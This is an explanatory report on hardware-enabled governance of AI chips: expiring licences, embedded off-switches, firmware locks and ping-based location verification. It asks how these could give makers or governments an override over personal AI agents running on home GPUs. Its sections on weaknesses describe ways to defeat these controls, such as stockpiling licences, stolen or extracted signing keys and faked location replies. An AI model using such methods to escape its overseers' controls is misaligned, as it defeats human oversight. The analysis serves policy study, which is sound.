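# Chip-level governance mechanisms as a means of control over personal AI agents

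## Personal AI agents and the case for governing chips

Chip-level governance mechanisms, also called hardware-enabled mechanisms, are functions in a computer chip, or in the low-level software that starts it, that act on behalf of someone other than the chip's owner to report on, limit or stop its use. Their proponents have mostly had data centres in mind, and hope to use the mechanisms to enforce export controls and check compliance with future AI treaties. The mechanisms also matter to private individuals, because companies now sell personal AI agents to the public and some people run such agents on their own machines. A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person across tasks and accounts. No provider can suspend an agent that runs entirely on its owner's hardware, but the agent still needs a chip. A maker or government that could stop that chip remotely would hold an override,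 meaning the power to stop, slow or set conditions on the use of someone else's hardware.

### Hosted and self-hosted agents

An AI agent can act for its user as well as answer questions. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) notes that a chatbot helps to draft a reply to an email, while an agent can in theory receive the message, work out what its user would want to say and send the response. An agent consists of a large language model connected to ordinary software that gives it a browser, a mailbox and other tools. The model picks a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

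Meta and OpenAI both launched agents of this kind in September 2026. Meta's Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software inside a larger one) that holds both the agent and the user's data. *Introducing dots* describes OpenAI's Dots as "always-on agents", and Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that each Dot works from its own cloud computer. A Dot can reach more than 4,000 apps and looks for useful work when nobody has given it any. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, his agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists everyday uses that include watching for apartments within a budget and starting a refund request when a recently bought television drops in price.

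Both products run on computers the company owns, so OpenAI already has an override. Riley reports that actions involving a user's accounts must first pass an automatic review, and that a monitoring system can pause or stop an agent over a safety concern. A government that wanted to stop a particular Dot could go to OpenAI, without anyone needing a special chip.

OpenClaw, by contrast, runs on the user's own machine. It is a free, open-source agent program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent*, a guide from August 2026, lists only modest requirements for the agent software, a Linux computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and 20 gigabytes of free storage. These figures don't cover the language model, which the guide says users can supply in two ways. The simpler way is to paste in an API key, a secret code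 that lets the program send requests to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model then runs in a data centre, and the company can cancel the key. Alternatively, a user with a suitable graphics chip can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers that make up the model) anyone may copy and run. From here on, "self-hosted" refers only to this second arrangement, in which the whole agent runs on the owner's hardware.

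### What a home machine can run

To train a model, a developer adjusts billions of parameters by passing enormous amounts of data through it, typically on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model is called inference. At each step, the chip does a fixed amount of arithmetic with the parameters to add a little more text to the text it is given. A personal agent mostly needs inference, and one chip may be enough for that.

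The chip in question is an AI accelerator, built for the arithmetic that AI models use. Nvidia's H100 is a data-centre example. A gaming graphics processor (GPU) such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 does much the same work with less memory, and memory usually limits which models people can run at home. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits easily into the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.3, one of the models that TechRadar suggests, takes up 35 gigabytes and does not quite fit. Its owner would have to compress it further or keep part of it in the computer's main memory, which is much slower.

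In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, then priced under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. For open-weight models of any size, including those far too large for a gaming computer, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The gap had been around three months in October 2025, according to its *Open-weight models*. If the older estimate for home hardware still roughly holds, a good gaming computer in December 2026 can run models close to the best of late 2025 or the first half of 2026.

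Benchmarks leave out some of the difficulty of running an agent. Agents use more computation than chatbots because they work through many steps for each request. OpenAI's head of consumer ChatGPT called Dots "compute-heavy", and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that the company made its models more efficient before extending Dots from its $100 subscription to the $20 one on 2 December. Reviewers disagree about how easy self-hosting is. TechRadar's writer found it less complicated than it used to be, while Ahmed (2026), in *Setting up OpenClaw isn’t as straightforward*, warns against expecting too much of local AI on modest hardware. In late 2026, a self-hosted agent is a realistic option for someone with some patience and a recent GPU, and the GPU is the part through which an outsider could control the agent.

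### Firmware, signatures and keys

The owner of a computer can usually replace its operating system and delete any program. Firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip, is harder to change because many modern chips run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked numbers. The manufacturer keeps one, the private key, secret and puts the other, the public key, into every chip it makes. To sign a piece of firmware, the manufacturer reduces the file to a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes completely if even one character of the file changes. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The chip recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches. Anyone can run that check, but no known method lets an ordinary computer derive the private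 key from the public one in any practical time. The chip's owner can therefore read the public key and study the firmware, and still be unable to produce a modified version that the chip will accept.

Manufacturers adopted this arrangement, known as secure boot, because it keeps out malicious firmware that would otherwise survive reinstalling the operating system. The H100 has it, with keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture. The H100 can also perform attestation, issuing a signed statement about the software it is running that a distant party can check without trusting the owner. A chip that also requires a signed, expiring message, called a licence, to keep working is a short technical step further.

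### Why chips

A government that wants to control AI could regulate data, algorithms, finished models or the people who use them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey by an engineer at the University of Chester, gives the standard case for regulating computing power instead, and credits it to two groups of policy researchers led by Girish Sastry and Lennart Heim. Computing power is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply a chip. It is also quantifiable, because one can count the arithmetic operations and use the total as a rough proxy for what a model can do.

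Unlike chips, model files can be downloaded and copied. Ansari notes that once a developer has released open weights, nobody can recall or patch the copies.

However, this case was built around training, and it is weaker for an agent running on a home computer. Such an agent is much less detectable. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used approximately 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, while a gaming computer drawing 600 watts around the clock would use about 14, which is hard to tell from an electric heater's use. Counting operations does not help much either. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a home agent with a 30-billion-parameter model that processed ten million tokens a day would need more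 than 40,000 years to reach that figure. Excludability still applies, but in its ordinary form it works only at the point of sale and does not affect chips people already own.

Chips for home use also come from a small number of suppliers. As of 2023, three companies dominated the manufacture of advanced logic chips: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Fewer than two dozen facilities made the more advanced grades of chip. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest circuits. A rule binding a few firms could therefore put a new function into nearly every advanced chip sold afterwards, whether the buyer was a cloud company or a home gamer.

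Some doubt that this leverage is worth much. Milton Mueller, whom Ansari treats as the strongest sceptic, argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", and that governing it as a general capability would take an unrealistic degree of control over computers everywhere. The leverage may also be temporary, because better algorithms reduce the hardware needed for a given ability each year and China is investing heavily in its own chip factories. Ansari expects manufacturing concentration to last until about 2032 on a pessimistic view and about 2036 on an optimistic one. Heim and his colleagues, who helped to make the case for governing computing power, also warn that intrusive versions could infringe civil liberties.

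### From export controls to a list of twenty mechanisms

Much of the present discussion goes back to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report responded to the smuggling of advanced AI chips into China despite US export restrictions. Customs officers can do nothing about a chip that has already crossed the border, so the report proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the firmware was valid and up to date, and that the chip had a current operating licence if the rules required one. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from working.

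CNAS argued that most of the technology needed for chip-level governance already existed. iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to keep out unauthorised applications, Google uses them to check remotely that chips in its data centres are uncompromised, and some multiplayer games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. However, the existing technology could not yet withstand a capable attacker with physical access to the hardware. The report estimated that leading firms could add this protection with 18 months to 4 years of work. It also rejected secret monitoring and "back doors".

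CNAS wanted the mechanisms primarily on data-centre chips, and hoped that manufacturers would make gaming GPUs different enough to be exempt. But it added that limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs might be useful if governments came to restrict exports of those as well. CNAS also wrote that once the features were in the chips, "they need not be used immediately", and could serve for quick responses to later developments. This is the uncomfortable part of the proposal for an owner, because a control installed for one purpose may be used for another ten years later.

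Later the same year, a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND proposed more specific designs. According to Ansari, one would cut a GPU to 1% of its performance when its licence expired, and another would restrict fast communication to a fixed group of chips. Later work proposed off-switches spread across the chip and a guarded companion processor called flexHEG. The idea also reached the US Congress in the Chip Security Act, a bill on verifying the location of exported chips.

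By April 2026, Ansari had sorted chip-governance proposals into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring what chips do, six for verifying claims about their use, and seven for enforcement. Ansari rated the readiness of each, sometimes giving different versions of the same mechanism different ratings.

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; recognising AI workloads; power monitoring; trade data | Physical inspection | Refusing cloud access; export controls; reporting of large training runs |
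| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers; location checks in software; chip registries | Attestation with existing commercial chips | Limits on cluster size; controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip | Attestation of workloads; proof of training; flexHEG records; attestation that withstands hostile states | Off-switches in the chip; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
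| Speculative | | Approval of training runs by several parties' keys | Networking limits in the chip |

Ansari's main finding is that a treaty between rivals would rely on operation counters, proofs of training and off-switches in the chip, all of which still need research. Inspections matter to treaties too, and inspectors could start now. But on the estimates Ansari adopts, the on-chip mechanisms need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to spread widely. They would then come into general use at about the time when manufacturing concentration may be fading.

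Sorting the same list by which mechanisms could affect a computer in a private home gives a similar result. Billing records, identity checks and refusals of service all work through cloud companies, and Ansari notes that they don't cover machines on the owner's premises. Export controls don't apply after the sale. Nearly every mechanism that could still work once a chip is in someone's home is a function of the chip itself, and apart from software location checks and present-day attestation, those functions are in the bottom half of the table. Ansari also rates off-switches and remote disablement as having limited applicability to domestic regulation, which is what a government would use for its own citizens' agents. These ratings are one engineer's reading of the published literature, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private.

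Ansari found almost no work on governing inference, so the field has barely considered the case of a finished model that runs for one person. This gives owners only limited comfort, because a chip that won't start can't perform training or inference, whatever its designers intended. Someone who moves an agent from OpenAI's cloud to a home computer is no longer under the control of the agent's supplier, but may still be under the control of the chip's supplier.

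## Remote licensing

A chip's supplier can keep that control most directly through an operating licence. CNAS likened this to the product licences that unlock commercial software, and expected the manufacturer or a regulator to renew it periodically. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) presents the idea as the "ultimate kill switch". It also describes milder products such as Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch, which halts an agent by blocking its credentials. Someone who runs an agent at home can get around such a block by giving the agent new credentials for their own accounts, but they can't sign a licence for their own chip.

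### A switch that works by running out

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues, 2025), the main description of the flexHEG processor, calls expiring licences the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. The reason is that a message telling the chip to stop would have to pass through the owner's equipment, and an owner who expected it could unplug the network cable or filter it out.

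A chip with what engineers call a dead-man's switch stops unless it has recently received permission to run, so an owner who blocks incoming messages will cause it to stop. The name comes from the pedal that a train driver has to keep pressed, which brakes the train if the driver collapses and releases it.

Licensing still constrains the agent when the computer is offline. A licence is a small file, and Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that someone could carry it to an isolated chip on a physical drive. They add that the authoriser, who holds the private key that signs licences, could renew them only for chips that report their activity or location. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap, Thorsteinson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement as a "pause button" that governments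 could press long after the chips had left the factory.

The arrangement has two drawbacks. An authoriser can stop a chip only by declining the next renewal and waiting for the existing permission to expire. And if the authoriser can't issue renewals, because of bankruptcy or a fire for example, all the chips stop even though it never decided to stop them.

### Inside a security block

The most detailed design comes from the researcher James Petrie. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across an AI accelerator. Each block works independently and goes through the same cycle:

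1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and passes it out of the chip.
2. The owner's computer forwards the nonce to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with its private key. The signed message is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit, and checks that the licence matches its current nonce.
5. If both checks succeed, the block adds a set amount to a counter, the usage allowance. It then subtracts one for each operation it performs, and at zero it stops.

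The nonce, a random number, prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. Once a block has accepted a licence, it requests the next one with a new nonce, for which the old signature is not valid. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce repeats one that already has a licence at about 1 in 10²⁵.

Petrie would give each block a simple but critical job, so that the chip's results become useless when enough blocks stop. A block might do part of the chip's addition, or route data packets left or right according to the first digit of their address. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks, in thousands of separate places, without damaging the working circuits beside them, whereas in computer security an attacker usually has to succeed only once.

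The blocks take up little room. Checking a signature of the kind Petrie chose takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block, since the random number generator needs only about 70. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. The traffic is small too. Ten thousand nonces of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. (Petrie's own figure of about 10 kilobytes fits a chip with around a thousand blocks.)

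The engineering would cost more than the silicon. Petrie expects the blocks to complicate a chip's physical layout, and a flaw in the blocks could disable chips that their owners were entitled to use. His design also requires cooperation from the leading chip designers and years of manufacturing lead time. Ansari rates off-switches of this kind as having no working prototype, and the survey quotes Sastry's group calling remote enforcement in hardware "highly speculative".

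In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a small mechanism related to remote licensing. It is a gate between a processor and an accelerator running a language model, and it starts only jobs that a separate authority has approved. When El-Hadedy tested it, all 21,000 jobs with valid approval got through, while the gate blocked every one of the 14,700 that were altered or reused an earlier approval. Checking a job took about ten microseconds, which came to roughly two milliseconds for each pass through the model, since a pass consisted of 210 jobs.

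This is good evidence that hardware can check permissions quickly enough to be practical. Whether it can restrain a determined owner is less clear, and the evidence for that is weak, because El-Hadedy designed the gate against faulty or hostile software, excluded physical attacks, and assumed that someone trustworthy controls the key and the reset. The gate also approves individual jobs and does not use a licence that expires.

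### The quicker firmware version

A year earlier, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) had described a version that needs no new silicon. The manufacturer would issue signed firmware that prevents the chip from computing without a licence. Each licence has a serial number and allows one specific chip to run for a set number of clock cycles. The chip verifies the signature, checks that the serial number is higher than any it has already used, records the number and starts counting down the cycles. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little under six days at two billion cycles a second.

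He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that existing chips could have the feature within a year, compared with two to four years for a hardware version. He thought the programming would probably be simpler than it was for the restriction on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because a licence doesn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary parts: secure boot, some memory that is hard to alter from outside, and rollback protection, a counter that prevents the owner from going back to older firmware.

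The firmware design is weaker than the later one because it relies on a few components rather than thousands. An attacker might tamper with the wires that feed the usage meter, or rewrite the record of used licences if the chip keeps it in ordinary flash memory. If the manufacturer signed a release with a software bug, an owner could stay on that release and exploit the bug indefinitely, because rollback protection blocks only versions older than the one the chip has recorded.

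Owners also have to install the update on chips they have already bought, and rollback protection does nothing until they have done so once. Petrie suggests that governments compel the update, or that owners who refuse it lose their warranty or their favourable treatment in future export applications. The export penalty might persuade a company that plans to order ten thousand more chips, but someone with one working graphics card and no plans to buy more could leave the old firmware in place.

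### Slowing a chip, and Intel's commercial version

Both of Petrie's designs halt the chip when the allowance reaches zero. RAND's 1% scheme, offline licensing, only slows it. If the slowdown affected all of a chip's work equally, a home machine that had produced 100 tokens a second would produce one, and an agent's task that needed 20,000 tokens would take about five and a half hours instead of a little over three minutes. The agent would be almost useless, but the owner would still have a working computer. This matters more at home than in a data centre because a gaming GPU usually runs the display too, so a complete halt would stop games and perhaps the display along with the agent.

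According to Ansari, RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product. Intel offered it on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors, which left the factory with some features locked, including circuits for moving and compressing data and for managing storage. Customers could pay once to activate a feature permanently or pay according to use. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Finalizes 'Intel on Demand' Pay-As-You-Go Mechanism for CPUs* describes the licence as a certificate and an activation file that together unlocked a feature on one particular processor.

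On Demand shows that a large chipmaker can sell processors whose abilities depend on a message that arrives after the sale. It is much less useful as a model for an override, because a Xeon without a licence still worked as a processor, and a customer who had bought a permanent activation never had to renew it.

Even this mild version seems to have failed. TechSpot reports that Intel archived On Demand's public code on 10 November 2025 and no longer plans to support it. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the newer Xeon 6 chips lack the feature, and suggests that its unpopularity was the likely reason. Buyers who dislike a lock can avoid it as long as somebody sells a chip without one. A legal requirement on every manufacturer would remove that choice, so On Demand's failure is weak evidence about whether a compulsory scheme would survive.

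### One machine at home

Petrie's example is a data-centre chip, and his stated goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. He doesn't propose putting his blocks in home computers, but the circuit would work the same way there. For example, a future gaming GPU could contain 10,000 of the blocks, and its owner could use it to run OpenClaw with an open-weight model.

When the owner switches the computer on, every allowance is at zero. The GPU sends out its 10,000 nonces, and software forwards them to the authoriser, which sends back the licences if it agrees. With a good connection this might take a few seconds, and the owner might never notice. If the authoriser refuses, the agent can't start.

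The reset at power-on would matter little for a data-centre chip that runs for months at a time, but home computers shut down at night, restart for updates and lose power in storms. Each restart wipes any remaining allowance and produces new nonces, so the owner can't keep a spare licence. In the firmware design, a restart also cancels the rest of a partly used licence, but the chip can store several unused ones for later restarts. Petrie lists such stockpiling among the attacks on his system and suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

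Frequent restarts would also use up some of the backup circuits. Petrie recommends mixing in blocks that work differently, so that no single flaw unlocks the whole chip. One variant replaces the random number with a counter in memory that the chip can write only once. The counter has about 2,000 bits, enough for a licence a day for five years. A computer started twice a day would use them up in under three years, after which the block could not produce a new number.

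Another variant uses no cryptography. The block shares a 10,000-bit secret with the authoriser, and each licence must contain 50 of those bits, chosen at random. Petrie assumes monthly licences and few resets, so at most half of the secret would be exposed after five years. With one restart a day, more than four fifths would be exposed after one year, and the block would be much easier to fool. A version for home use would need to preserve the allowance while the power is off, in memory that the owner can't rewrite.

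An allowance that counts operations takes longer to run out when an agent uses its chip lightly, as one that waits for email most of the day does. An allowance that lasted one day on a busy data-centre chip would last ten days on a home card working a tenth as hard, provided that the computer stayed on. An authoriser trying to halt that agent would have to wait the ten days or give home users much smaller allowances.

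The authoriser would also have to know which agent it was halting. Petrie's main type of block sends out only a random number (a nonce), and his paper does not cover how the authoriser decides whether to grant a licence. An owner whose requests had been refused could ask a friend to submit the nonces. To prevent this, the authoriser would have to check identities, limit the number of licences per customer or require the chip to identify itself. The firmware design does identify the chip, because every licence contains its device number. Without such a measure, the embedded blocks are better suited to stopping everyone's chips at once than one person's.

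The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock chips in bulk. Such a project could edit circuits with a focused ion beam, but it would need to make thousands of precise edits on every chip, and the newest circuits have features smaller than most of these tools can resolve. The design would still meet its goal if a well-equipped laboratory occasionally unlocked a single chip. Ordinary owners don't have ion beams, so a lock designed to stop smugglers would probably stop most individuals too, at least until someone found a simple method that others could copy. Locks on consumer devices tend to fail this way.

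A licensing scheme could also leave home agents unrestricted. Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues suggest that a chip with an expired licence could fall back on a "baseline ruleset", a short list of things it may always do, which they compare to a bill of rights. The list might allow any work on a small enough group of chips, or allow particular models that an authority has signed as safe. They consider it largely futile to restrict very small computations, because bad actors will always find some unrestricted hardware, and they imagine a world in which most inference chips run without a licence.

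A personal agent on one GPU would easily fit within such rules. However, the list has to be hard to change to protect owners, so any loophole in it would be permanent, and somebody still has to decide what goes on it. The embedded blocks Petrie describes have no fallback and stop when the allowance runs out.

### Lost keys, stolen keys and cut connections

The public key in each of Petrie's main blocks is stored in mask ROM, a kind of memory whose contents are part of the circuit's pattern. He chose this so that nobody could load the wrong key after manufacture, by accident or on purpose. It also means that nobody can appoint a new authoriser for an existing chip. If a parliament repealed the licensing law, the chips would still require licences. The authoriser would have to keep its signing service running for as long as anyone used the chips, or publish the private key so that owners could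 sign their own licences.

The firmware design stores the regulator's public key in firmware, where the manufacturer can replace it with a signed update. Such an update could end the scheme or put a different authoriser in charge of chips that people bought years before. The manufacturer therefore controls the override and can pass it on, whereas in the embedded design it stays with whoever holds the original key.

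Petrie discusses what happens when the authoriser loses control of its keys. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would be permanently disabled. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, storing the keys in special hardware, and guarding the buildings. A signing service can also end without an attack, if the company loses interest in it. When Intel dropped On Demand, customers with permanent activations should have been able to keep using them. But if a company dropped a signing service for home GPUs, each card would stop when its allowance ran out or at its next restart, whichever came first.

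A thief with the private key could sign unlimited licences, and if the key appeared online, so could every chip owner. The authoriser could not cancel the stolen key, because the chips cannot be updated to accept a new one. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key unlocks only some of them, and requiring several independent parties to sign together. He also recommends that some blocks use methods that quantum computers can't break, since a quantum computer might one day calculate the private key from the public one.

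The last external failure he considers is a cut in communications between the chips and the authoriser. He proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried drives as a backup. A home user whose broadband failed could send the nonces through a mobile phone, but not during a government blackout that also shut down the mobile network. Long licences help only if the computer stays on, because a power cut erases the remaining allowance. If a storm took out both the electricity and the local network, the agent would have to wait for both to return before it could run again.

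## Verifying where a chip is

An authoriser who can refuse a licence needs grounds for refusing, and the one that most interests American legislators is the chip's location. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite US export controls. Location verification means checking where a chip is without relying on its owner's word. The leading method measures how quickly the chip responds to a message.

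### From milliseconds to kilometres

The check starts at a landmark, a trusted server in a known place. The landmark sends the chip a nonce, which the chip signs with its own private key and returns. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. In Petrie's licence request the roles are reversed, with the chip sending the nonce and the licence issuer signing it.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to travel out and back, so only half of the round-trip time counts towards the distance:

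maximum distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in ms ÷ 2)

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. Light needs only 3 of the 10 milliseconds for the round trip, and routers, indirect cables and the signing take up the rest. Nobody can tell from the total how much of it was travel, so the only safe conclusion is that the chip is within 1,000 km. That is enough to rule out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds.

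If the same chip answered after 30 milliseconds, the circle would grow to 3,000 km and include Shenzhen. The chip might be there, or it might still be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested line. An owner can delay a reply, but this only widens the circle. To seem nearer than it is, the chip would have to reply sooner, and it can't sign a nonce it hasn't yet received.

With several landmark servers, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. Adding servers narrows this area only up to a point. If every reply contains at least 2 milliseconds of unexplained delay, every circle reaches at least 200 km beyond the chip, so the overlap includes everywhere within 200 km of it. Even a 0.3-millisecond delay corresponds to 30 km at fibre speed, and the VPN company IVPN gives the example of a router on the writer's own home network that takes that long to answer.

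A verifier can narrow the estimate by assuming that signals travel at typical internet speeds, which are well below the physical limit, but this makes the check easier to cheat. If the verifier assumes 100 km per millisecond, a 20-millisecond reply seems to come from within 1,000 km, but over a direct private cable it could come from 2,000 km away. The limit of 200 km per millisecond holds only for ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier worried about private radio links would have to assume that a 10-millisecond reply could come from up to 1,500 km away.

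The method also assumes that the private key has never left the chip. If smugglers extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen and copied it to an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer would answer on time and pass the check. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might be able to do this. They propose recognising each GPU by measurable quirks in its hardware. In small-scale tests, their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but it is still unclear whether the technique could tell hundreds of thousands of chips apart.

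### The 2024 proposal and the H100 trial

The proposal to use timing to locate AI chips draws heavily on work by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from 2024, compared timing with two more precise alternatives. GPS can place a device to within 3 to 100 metres, but its signals may not reach inside a data centre, and someone can fake them with about $200 of equipment. Nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi routers can place a device to within 50 to 500 metres in a city, but they are also insecure, and the chip would typically need an antenna. Timing is precise only to within 10 to 1,000 km, but IAPS preferred it because it is harder to fake and probably needs no new hardware.

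IAPS distinguished between showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country and finding a chip that could be anywhere. It thought manufacturers should probably build in a way to do the first as soon as possible, but that a general system for finding chips still had unsolved problems. It also suggested a central registry listing each chip's identifier, buyer and intended location. Mobile phones already work in a similar way. Each phone sends the network a unique number, and the network can refuse service to a phone reported stolen.

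In 2024 IAPS expected the whole system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That now looks low, because Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The system would still be cheap compared with the chips it would protect. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* values 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each, which is about what one landmark costs per year.

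Transformer also reports a successful demonstration on H100 chips, with Google cloud servers as landmarks. According to Petrie, Nvidia's documents show that the necessary key is already in the processors. The demonstration is good evidence that the method works on chips people already own, but Transformer describes no attempt to fool the check, so it is not evidence that the method is secure.

The chip industry has been less encouraging in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him they could track chips. Foster has an interest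 in the bill and has nothing from Nvidia in writing, but the H100 demonstration supports his account.

### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more detailed and more cautious. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judged each method on four criteria, which were roughly whether an outsider could confirm the result (verifiability), how precise the result was (accuracy), how well the method resisted cheating (security), and whether a regulator could keep repeating it (repeatability).

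Feldgoise told Tavenner that they had reviewed inspections done physically, by mail and by video, as well as inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria. The others failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. For example, Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a dishonest owner could use AI to fabricate the footage for a video inspection.

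CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not beat pings in any of them. CSET calls the cost of a ping system "feasible but non-trivial", and expects the advantage of pings to grow as companies install more chips. A suspicious ping is only a lead, so inspectors would still have to visit the building.

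CSET wants a single body to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and to be responsible for reporting any that have moved. That body could be the chip designers, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. CSET would have a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It advises regulators to let companies try their own methods first, and to consider prescribing one after a testing period.

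CSET says that the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays two of them from Tech Times. First, pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so they can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. By the arithmetic above, even that accuracy allows only a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay. Second, pings can't show who is using a chip, which is a serious gap when a Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia over the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the same objection, noting that a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's local customers or an intermediary with ties to China.

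Avellar adds that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Voltgrid News reports that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted, while Burga considers faking locations very difficult at scale. Both could be right, since a government laboratory might be able to do it for some chips even if a smuggling ring might not be able to do it for thousands. CSET supports pings because it expects them to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, even if they don't stop every cheat.

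### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can partly verify a chip's location. In December 2025 it announced an optional service for monitoring data-centre GPUs, which it later named Fleet Intelligence. According to TechInformed, which drew on a Reuters report, the service could estimate a chip's location from the time it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia told CNBC, in a report carried by Vietnam Star, that the software had no "kill switch" that would let anyone disable a chip.

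The customer installs a small monitoring program on each machine. According to Nvidia, the program can read data but not change the machine's settings, and its source code is public so that customers can check this. It reports how busy each GPU is, its power use, temperature and errors, and the state of its network connections. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also performs attestation, checking daily that nobody has tampered with the firmware. The older H100 supports the monitoring but not the attestation.

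Nvidia later moved to make the service mandatory for some companies. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a claim that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced a wider compliance programme. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPUs, based outside the United States. The software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what will happen to companies that refuse.

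None of this currently affects gaming computers. Fleet Intelligence supports only data-centre GPUs, which excludes the RTX 5090 even though it belongs to the Blackwell generation. An owner could also delete the monitoring program, since it isn't part of the chip's firmware. But in less than a year, Nvidia went from offering the service as an option to planning to make it a condition of doing business, without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

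### A ping from a home machine

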